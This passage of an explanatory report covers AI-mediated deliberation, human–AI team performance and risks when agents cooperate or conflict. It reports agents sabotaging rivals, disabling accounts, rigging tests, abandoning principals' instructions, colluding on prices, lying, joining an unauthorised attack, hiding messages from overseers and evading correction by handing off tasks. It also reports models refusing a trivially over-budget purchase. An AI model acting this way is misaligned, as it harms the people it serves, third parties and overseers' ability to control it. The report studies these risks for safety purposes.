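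In 75 groups, members compared the machine's statement with one by a participant whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Tessler and colleagues did not test professional mediators. The critique round also helped, because members preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases.

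The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split 4 to 1 scores 80 - 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation. When one member of a group split 3 to 2 joins the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so the average change equals about one such switch in every five discussions. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, the scores didn't change.

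That comparison suggests that reading other people's views isn't enough to bring a group closer to agreement. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general. Because the people in the comparison group didn't talk to each other either, the experiment can't show whether an ordinary conversation would have worked better.

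### Objections to mediated agreement

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that participants had no say in what they discussed. A language model generated the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. He acknowledges that a group could use the machine to discuss a question of its own, so his objection applies more to the experiment than to the machine.

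The loss of direct exchange is harder to fix because the design has members write and vote alone, so they never have to answer one another's arguments. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that deliberation also builds trust, empathy and mutual respect, none of which the experiments measured. The machine might find wording that everyone accepts without resolving the conflict behind it.

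Tessler and several co-authors responded to such concerns in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. They point out that people may speak more openly in private and that most participants felt they had influenced the result, but they accept that a lack of trust could make an agreement harder to carry out. Trust matters more for Ana's team than for strangers discussing the voting age, because teammates who agree to work evenings then have to do it together.

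A mediator also has to decide how much weight to give a minority. When groups disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. A statistical measure of the text gave the minority's views a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. However, outside raters found the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view, and members' opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The essay suggests that designers could choose a voting rule that gives minorities more influence, but somebody would then have to decide how much.

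Another criticism is that the machine treats agreement as the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not see consensus as the purpose of deliberation. In the essay, Tessler and his co-authors reply that a statement can also record what a group still disagrees about. But the developers trained the system to maximise approval, which may favour vague wording over a clear account of a dispute. Tessler and his co-authors also warn of short, bland statements in larger groups.

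The system also relies on people being sincere. If Ana exaggerates her objection to working evenings, the draft may change in her favor more than her real view justifies.

Later work takes different approaches to involving more people. The essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check the statement at every stage, but nobody has yet shown that this works at full scale. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus themselves.

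*Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf, because a faster mediator doesn't save participants the work of reading, writing and returning as the discussion develops. The representatives have to share information and reach agreement among themselves.

### Agents deciding among themselves

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested how well agents make decisions together when each has only part of the information. They used three kinds of task. In two of them, a pair of agents planned a menu, and one might know which ingredients were available while the other knew what the guests liked. In the third, a leader and two workers divided up jobs, and each knew only its own resources and part of the shared ones.

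All agents in a team ran on the same model and shared one score. The best possible plan scored 100, and an unworkable plan scored 0. The researchers also gave all the information to a single agent for comparison. In each cell below, the team's score comes first and the single agent's second:

| Model | Menu, guests' tastes given as numbers | Menu, guests' tastes described in words | Dividing jobs |
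|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-5.1 teams did much worse when tastes were described in words, mainly because they often failed to produce a workable menu. They produced one in only 60% of these tasks, but those menus scored about 93 on average (56 / 0.6), slightly above the single agent's average.

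Discussion sometimes helped a weaker model. With a calculator and a planning program, teams running on GPT-4.1 mini scored 68.0 at dividing jobs, compared with 44.8 for a single agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion helps agents notice and correct mistakes. They switched off the models' internal reasoning to make the comparison fair, so the scores may understate what these models can do.

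An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used shared facts to lead groups towards the wrong answer, which the menu tasks did not do. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that should have decided the matter for the right one.

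In 400 trials per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time with the other Claude models tested, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every trial, so the models could work out the answer, but the groups failed to pool the facts and give them enough weight.

### Conformity and copies of one model

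Conformity means going along with a group despite having evidence that it is wrong. Anthropic compares its results with those from human groups, where members may never mention what only they know, or may stop arguing their point once a consensus forms. In the supplier example, Carla's agent might mention the free repairs, hear that everyone else prefers North, and vote for North.

Making agents more stubborn isn't a general solution. Agents also have to ignore unreliable sources, and some models in another of Anthropic's experiments did this poorly. An agent that trusts others less is harder to deceive, but also less likely to listen to a lone colleague with decisive evidence. It needs to judge the evidence and its source, not just how many others agree.

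Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without influencing each other, because they often respond alike to similar instructions and information. In an Anthropic coding experiment, for example, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. A large majority among such agents is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

To see how much weaker, suppose an agent is right 70% of the time. If three agents judge independently, the probability that at least two are right is

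0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Now suppose that copies of one model all give the same answer in 80% of cases, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. They judge independently only in the other 20%. Three copies are then right with probability

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.784 ≈ 0.717.

Adding more copies helps only in the 20% of cases where they judge independently. Even if the group always got those cases right, its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, so three independent agents would do better than any number of these copies. If the copies discuss the question before voting, conformity may reduce their independence further.

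Copies of the same agent are still useful for gathering information. Four copies that each read a different contract can bring the team facts from all four. If they all read the same contract, their agreement is little better evidence than one agent's opinion. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Ana's team could ask every person and agent to write down the facts they know before anyone names a favourite. That would get Carla's free repairs onto the list before a consensus could discourage her from mentioning them, although the group would still have to weigh them properly. A written list would help less with a question of values, such as whether to work evenings. If everyone sent a representative running on the same model, an apparent consensus could partly reflect the model's tendencies rather than what the people wanted.

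## How mixed teams perform at work

After choosing a supplier, Ana's team still has to check invoices, announce the trial and prepare it. An agent may help Ana do one of these jobs better than she would alone, but the agent might do it better still without her. Evaluating a mixed team therefore requires scoring the person alone, the AI alone and the team together.

### Improvement without synergy

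Suppose Ana sorts 80% of the invoices correctly, her agent sorts 85%, and together they sort 83%. Ana does better with the agent than alone, which researchers call augmentation. Synergy means that the team does better than the better of the two alone, and this team doesn't:

augmentation = 83 - 80 = 3 points

synergy = 83 - 85 = -2 points.

Augmentation is the useful measure where law, ethics or safety requires a person to take part. Elsewhere, negative synergy means that either the person or the machine should do the job alone, at least judging by the measured result.

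*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of scores). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
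|---|---|---|
| Team and person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and the better of person and AI | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| The same, when deciding | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| The same, when creating | +0.19 | -0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person is stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI is stronger | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |

Deciding means choosing from a fixed set of options, while creating means producing something open-ended, such as a text or picture. The difference in synergy between the two is statistically significant, and creating is the more promising for teams. But only 34 results concern creating, and their confidence interval includes zero, so they don't establish synergy in it.

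The comparison of strengths gives a clearer pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, exactly one of them is right about 48% of the time for reviews and 36% for birds. To reach the team scores, people must have sided with the right answer in about 60% of those cases for reviews and 86% for birds. For reviews, always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those cases, so people's own judgement made the result worse.

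In more than 95% of the teams, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. The negative average therefore mostly reflects people reviewing an AI's complete answer, and is weak evidence of how well Ana and her agent would do on a project they divide between them.

### What newer systems changed

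Most of those experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found 420 eligible papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The pattern was much the same. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = -0.35, with an interval from -0.52 to -0.18). When unusual experiments were left out, the loss shrank to -0.20 but was still significant. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of this research whether a team achieved synergy.

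AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a model from another company, agreed with 90% of the decisions it checked that were based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were similarly small. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 figure may be too high.

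Better models could make synergy harder to achieve. If Ana's agent improves from 85% to 95% and the team from 83% to 93%, Ana's gain over working alone rises from 3 points to 13, but the team still scores 2 points below the agent. For the team to beat the agent, she would need to contribute something that the stronger agent lacks.

Dividing the work may be one way to do that. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams that gave the person and the AI different parts of a task did better on both measures. Teams whose AI explained its output also showed larger gains over the person alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. But explanations could produce such gains without improving people's judgement, by persuading them to follow a stronger AI more often. *AutoAnalysis* tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and it treats the results as ideas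 for experiments.

### People and agents making advertisements

For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o in October 2024. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could see the shared workspace, send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate images. Only people could submit an advertisement, and nobody learned until afterwards whether their partner was a person.

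The October 2026 revision of the paper reports these results, apart from the number of advertisements, which follows from the totals:

| Result | Person and agent | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Advertisements per team | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Messages per person | 56% more | |
| Direct edits to the text per person | 73% fewer | |
| Text quality, on a 7-point scale | 0.32 higher | |
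| Image quality, on a 7-point scale | 0.14 lower | |

People working with an agent made 50% more advertisements per person than people working with a human partner, but two people together made more in total than one person with an agent. Part of the gain per person may come from the rules, which required both partners in a human pair to confirm each submission. Nobody in Ju and Aral's experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether the agent raised a person's output or a human partner lowered it.

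Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times. Click rates, costs per click and reading times did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team's advertisements. The estimate for clicks is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 6% fewer to 4% more for the teams with an agent.

Ju and Aral argue that the lack of an overall difference hides a benefit. Advertisements with better-rated text got more clicks, so they estimate that the agents' better text raised the click rate by about 1%. Since the average rate was 0.14%, that is between one and two extra clicks per 100,000 views. The estimate holds only if the text itself caused the extra clicks, and not something else that goes with good text. For a company buying advertisements, the lack of an overall difference matters more than this estimated benefit.

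Working with the agents led people to direct more and edit less, and a larger share of their messages was about the task. Their advertisements were also more alike, which could be a drawback for a company that wants many different ideas.

Among teams with an agent, those whose messages kept to the task produced advertisements that were rated higher. The paper also attributes higher productivity to these messages, but its coefficients imply that a person who wrote only about the task would produce just half an advertisement or so more than a person who never did. People chose how to communicate, so those who were better at the job may have written more about it.

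### Matching an agent's personality to a person's

The 1,258 people who worked with an agent also took part in a second test. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) instructed each agent to be high or low, at random, in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had measured the same traits in the people, so they could compare 25 combinations of human and agent traits.

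The three largest effects on overall quality were all harmful:

| Person | Agent | Change in quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | -0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | -0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | -0.26 |

Some other combinations improved the text or the images, but none significantly changed how people rated the teamwork after correction for the number of tests. In the three harmful combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more. This suggests an agent can make a team worse by being too compliant.

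The title is more optimistic than the results. The experiment provides stronger evidence for avoiding a few combinations than for choosing an ideal one, and neither similar nor opposite personalities consistently worked best. The instructions changed the agents' measured behaviour only a little, and another model might respond to them differently. According to MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI*, Ju and Aral have founded a company to personalise agents, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

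### A colleague or an AI at Procter & Gamble

The missing comparison with people working alone appears in an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Cybernetic Teammate* how 791 of its professionals worked on real problems in product development. Chance decided whether they worked alone or with a colleague, and whether they had AI:

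| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Baseline | Matched two people without AI |
| Two people | Matched one person with AI | AI added to an existing pair |

AI significantly improved performance, and one person with AI did as well as two people without it. This experiment gives stronger evidence of augmentation than the advertising experiment because it tested both individuals and pairs. But it had no AI-only group, so it doesn't measure synergy.

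Besides making good proposals, colleagues can share expertise and motivate each other, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues also looked at how people share expertise and whether they enjoy the work. According to *AI-Team*, Warwick Business School's summary of the study, AI broke down barriers between professions and affected how people felt. If Ana can get a technical answer from her agent, she may not need to interrupt Ben, but she may also miss a problem that he would have mentioned in passing.

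The experiment seems to have taken place in the summer of 2024, based on One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an account by members of the research team. So, like the advertising experiment, it predates the agents that companies use now. Those agents can do more of the work themselves, which may increase the gain but also makes a comparison with the AI alone more important.

### Why one team does better than another

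Research on human teams offers several explanations for these differences. One is a shared mental model, meaning that members have similar expectations about the task, their roles and how they will work. Chen and colleagues give the example of medical trauma teams, whose members can coordinate quickly because each knows what the others will do.

An instruction alone doesn't create that understanding. In an experiment that MIT Sloan describes, people and AI models had to imagine shopping for flour for a friend's birthday cake with a $10 limit, but the flour cost $10.01. The models almost always refused to buy it, while 92% of the people bought it. After researchers showed the models what people had decided and why, the models made similar choices, even in other areas such as hiring. Ana may likewise need to explain to her agent why a limit exists, so that it can distinguish a strict budget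 from a rough guide.

Team members also need to know who is good at what. Psychologists call this shared knowledge transactive memory. People in the advertising experiment seem to have learned this as they worked. When they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise between two people had no significant effect of this kind.

Team members keep this knowledge up to date by staying aware of what the others are doing. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes perceiving a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Ana might see that her agent has moved a delivery, understand that the laboratory is full that day, and expect the agent to write to the supplier next. If she sees only the new date, she may write to the supplier herself and contradict the agent.

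Clear roles help prevent such collisions. The advertising results suggest letting the agent draft the text while the person chooses the image, although Ju and Aral didn't test that division. Lou and colleagues add that roles also need some flexibility. If the agent can't interpret an unusual contract, Ana has to take over a job it normally does.

Whether she takes over at the right moment depends on how well her trust matches the agent's reliability. Suppose three-quarters of the invoices are routine, and the agent gets 95% of these right but only 55% of the unusual ones. That gives its overall score of 85%. Ana gets 80% of both kinds right. If she leaves the routine invoices to the agent and does the others herself, the team's score is

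0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 ≈ 0.91,

which is synergy. If she can't tell the two kinds apart and follows the agent at random half the time, the score is 82.5%, close to the 83% in the first example. Following it every time would give 85%. Ana therefore gains a little by trusting the agent more, but much more by knowing when to trust it.

Chen and colleagues point out that this is difficult because an AI system lacks the reputation and familiar role that help people interpret a colleague's mistakes. People may also take fluent writing as a sign that an answer is correct. Trust in a partner's competence affects whether people delegate to it, while trust in its good intentions and honesty affects whether they share information with it. For example, Ana might let her agent write an order without telling it her budget.

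Checking takes time, which accuracy scores leave out. Suppose Ana needs 30 minutes to write an order. Her agent drafts one in 2 minutes, she spends c minutes checking it, and the draft is usable with probability p. If she rewrites every unusable draft from scratch, the agent saves time when

2 + c + 30(1 - p) < 30, which is the same as p > (2 + c) / 30.

More than 40% of the drafts must be usable if checking takes 10 minutes, and more than 90% if it takes 25. The advertising experiment includes checking time indirectly, since every team had the same 40 minutes, but it doesn't show how long people spent checking or how many mistakes they missed.

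### What guidelines advise

Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, turned much of this research into practical advice. They held a workshop with 15 experts and reviewed 93 studies, from which they drew 481 recommendations. They grouped and revised these into 24 guidelines for the agent, the people working with it, the team's designers and the organisation.

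At the start, an agent should explain what it can and can't do, and the organisation should train its staff. During the work, the person and the agent should break the task down together. The agent should keep its actions visible and its messages short and practical, and show its sources and how uncertain it is. People should correct an agent that strays from the team's goals. Afterwards, the organisation should record what the team learned. It should also audit such teams from time to time.

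Ten more experts then judged the guidelines by applying them to imagined failures of an agent. The researchers discarded one expert's answers because their quality had dropped, probably from fatigue. The others found the advice relevant to programming and legal work but less so to a travel assistant. One asked who the team was in that case. Some worried that step-by-step explanations would encourage over-reliance, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information" in one guideline.

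This procedure tested whether experts found the advice clear, relevant and useful for thinking of precautions. It didn't test whether teams that follow the advice do better work, and all 25 experts came from academic institutions. For some of the guidelines, the syntheses and the advertising experiments provide indirect evidence:

| Advice | Closest evidence on results |
|---|---|
| Break the task down together | Dividing the work went with better results in *AutoAnalysis*, but this is a correlation |
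| Keep messages practical | Task messages went with better advertisements in Ju and Aral's experiment, also a correlation |
| Evaluate the agent's personality | Random assignment revealed some harmful combinations, with one 2024 model |
| Show sources and uncertainty | Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis |

None of these comparisons tests one of the guidelines as written. Yurrita and colleagues describe their guidelines as a starting point that organisations still need to evaluate and adapt. Ana's team could test one on a small scale by giving some invoices to Ana, some to the agent and the rest to both, with and without the guideline in force. The team would have to record the time spent as well as the mistakes.

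## How agents' cooperation breaks down or harms others

Ana can find her agent's mistakes by comparing its invoices with the right answers. That check won't reveal problems that arise between agents, because every agent may do its own job correctly and the result can still be bad. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide these problems into three types:

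- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals end up with a result that leaves a Pareto improvement unused.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when other people need them to compete or act independently.

Conflict in this sense can occur without hostility, as it does when Ana's and Ben's agents both keep their spare laboratory hours. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and predicting one another, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse because the agents' own goals work against the result people want.

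### Two halves that don't fit together

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but together the two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

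Tests with programming agents show that being able to talk isn't enough to prevent this, even though one agent could announce its choice and the others could follow. Suppose Ana and Ben share a program that lists laboratory bookings. Ana asks her agent to make the sorting ignore capitalization, and Ben asks his to add reverse sorting. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but combining them breaks the program or loses one of the changes, although a single line could do both jobs.

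Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of tasks like this for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In contradictory pairs, both agents have to change the same code, as in the sorting example. In complementary pairs, they write two parts that must connect, which can fail if, for example, one part returns a list and the other expects a different format. The agents work for different people, but both can get everything they asked for, so there is nothing to bargain over.

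For 85 of these pairs, the table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 completed both tasks. The last column gives the cost of the text the agents read and wrote in contradictory tasks, relative to a single agent's cost.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Aware of each other, but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
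| Free exchange of messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Told to announce and reconcile each change | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Free messages, and each knows the other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Six other combinations of model and software showed the same kind of drop when the agents worked in parallel. In 58% of Opus 4.8's failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. The agents usually discussed the right part of the program, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then departed from it. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

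*CooperBench* found similar failures with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairs of agents completed 25% of their tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. In 42% of the 50 failures reviewed by hand, an agent carried on as if its partner weren't doing work the partner had clearly described. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. Messages reduced overlapping edits but didn't raise the success rate, because agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

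Taking turns is the best-supported remedy for a pair of agents. It more than tripled success on contradictory tasks with almost no extra overhead, though the gain on complementary tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). It doesn't suit large groups, because each of 100 agents might have to wait for 99 others. The second agent can also undo the first one's work. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the history of earlier edits, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handovers, apparently because agents mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

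Agents that knew each other's task scored high, so another remedy may be for agents to pass on their principals' requests word for word, unless these are confidential. This would still have cost more than twice as much as taking turns.

Newer models have become better at combining their work, though not always by working together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, and all the games were bad. Groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never merged much of their work into the shared program. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only groups running on Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of it.

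### Three agents and one program

To study conflict between agents, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions, telling each to convert the same Python program to a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, which it ran 120 times per model for four hours each time.

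All the models soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic describes the sabotage as consistent but gives no rate for it. Its figures cover how the runs ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out;
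- by passivity, when all but one gave up;
- by truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop;
- not at all within the four hours.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making a truce.

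A truce can also fail the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which programming language made the program perform best. In one run, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their principals' instructions.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla had each given one of those instructions. Leaving the program in Python is worth 6 to each of them. A version in someone's chosen language is worth 10 to that person, but 0 to the other two because their staff can't maintain it. An endless fight is worth 0 to everybody. If Carla's agent wins the tournament, Carla gets 10 and Ana and Ben each get 0. The truce is a Pareto improvement on the fight, but Ana and Ben would both have been better off if no agent had touched the program, because their agents accepted 0 when their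 reservation value was 6.

In many other truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a person to step in. That leaves the decision with the principals, who may know of options the agents don't. Anthropic counts both results as truces, although only one of them protects Ana and Ben.

Conflict can also do damage without sabotage. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

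Hammond and colleagues list several remedies, including payments between agents, binding commitments and shared norms. They noted in early 2025 that methods for teaching simpler agents to reward or influence one another had not yet carried over to language models. Contracts and mediators have since increased cooperation among language models, but in games where every player knew the payoffs and who else was playing, whereas the agents in Anthropic's experiment first had to discover that they were in a dispute.

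Anthropic's results are evidence against relying on the suggestion that copies of one model might cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

Access rules are a simpler precaution. Letting only one agent at a time change the live program, and letting none remove another's access, would have prevented much of the sabotage. The agents would still have had to ask which language to use.

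### How sellers' agents keep prices high

Collusion is successful cooperation that harms someone outside it. Suppose two suppliers sell the same test kit, which costs each of them $10. Every week, 100 customers each buy one kit from the cheaper supplier, as long as it charges no more than $20. If the prices are equal, each supplier gets half the customers.

| Prices | First supplier's weekly profit | Second supplier's weekly profit |
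|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | $500 | $500 |
| First charges $19, second $20 | $900 | $0 |
| Both charge $11 | $50 | $50 |

Undercutting pays for a week, but if it starts a price war that ends at $11, both suppliers lose. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with T = 900, R = 500 and P = 50. Under grim trigger, the high price lasts if

δ ≥ (900 - 500) / (900 - 50) ≈ 0.47.

A program that changes prices every hour easily meets this condition, because it hardly matters whether a profit comes now or an hour later. Each supplier can see the other's price and respond to a cut, so neither has to propose anything.

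Pricing software can learn to collude by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, tested programs that used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each action will earn over time. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. They punished price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones.

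Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents built on language models set high prices without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, and concern about price wars helped keep them high.

High prices aren't inevitable, though, and can depend on how the agents are set up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), some agents set a new price every round after seeing the full price history, including their rival's prices. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even when the cheaper seller got every customer. Other agents received only a summary of their own results every 25 rounds, then chose how often to charge each possible price until the next update. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive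 price.

Collusion is also harder to sustain with more sellers. With five suppliers of test kits, each would earn $200 a week at a price of $20 and $20 a week at a price of $11, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.80. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a similar pattern with a small DeepSeek model. Collusion took about 195 rounds to appear with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five, it didn't appear within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs.

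Stronger models may need much less time to start colluding. In Anthropic's market experiments, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic's post doesn't report how far prices rose above cost, so it doesn't show how much buyers would lose.

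Evidence from real shops comes from older software. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, the stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' agents. Consumers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement. Agents in Microsoft's simulated market showed one such bias, a preference for the first offer.

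### What might stop collusion

Telling agents not to collude often isn't enough. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that seller agents could settle on high prices despite warnings when high prices were still profitable and nothing in the market enforced the ban on collusion.

Reading the agents' messages doesn't catch all collusion either, since Anthropic's agents could collude through a public price list. Agents may also hide messages in ordinary text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is now an old model, so today's stronger models may be harder to monitor.

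Results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that restricting what pricing agents see is more promising. But a seller has little reason to choose a design that lowers its own prices, so a regulator or marketplace would have to require it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a company has set up its agents, as well as the model and instructions.

Training can also affect how agents treat others. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending-machine businesses. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how Claude models there lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This supports Anthropic's explanation,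 but an agent without such training may be easier for others to exploit.

### Who is inside the arrangement

When the two suppliers charge $20 instead of $11, together they gain $900 a week and their customers lose $900. Each supplier's agent has understood its partner, kept to an arrangement and avoided a costly fight. Ana would want her agent to do the same in the shared laboratory, but here she is one of the customers paying $9 more.

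Whether an agent's disposition to cooperate is good depends on whom the cooperation includes. Training an agent to cooperate with other agents doesn't teach it to consider people who aren't represented. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test shared findings with one another, and many joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents.

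Claude's behaviour in the vending-machine test suggests that making agents less cooperative isn't a general solution. Ana needs an agent that releases spare hours to Ben, refuses to fix prices with a competitor, and ignores other agents that invite it to break into something. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to consider who would be worse off, which a teamwork score doesn't measure.

### Testing groups as well as agents

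Anderson's main lesson from the Hugging Face incident and others is that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. He cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent does. For example, if Ana tells an agent to stop, it might hand its unfinished task to another agent before stopping. Ana would have to test the group to discover this.

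Developers rarely test several agents together. Anderson found that the only such test in their published model reports was Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic ability tests for Claude Opus 5.

Anderson also warns that agents built on the same model may fail at the same time. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If their failures are independent, there is practically no chance that half of them will misbehave on the same day. If they always fail together, all 100 will misbehave on the same day about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but agents that fail together could do far more damage. He therefore recommends that monitoring systems use a different model from the agents they monitor, ideally one from a different model family.

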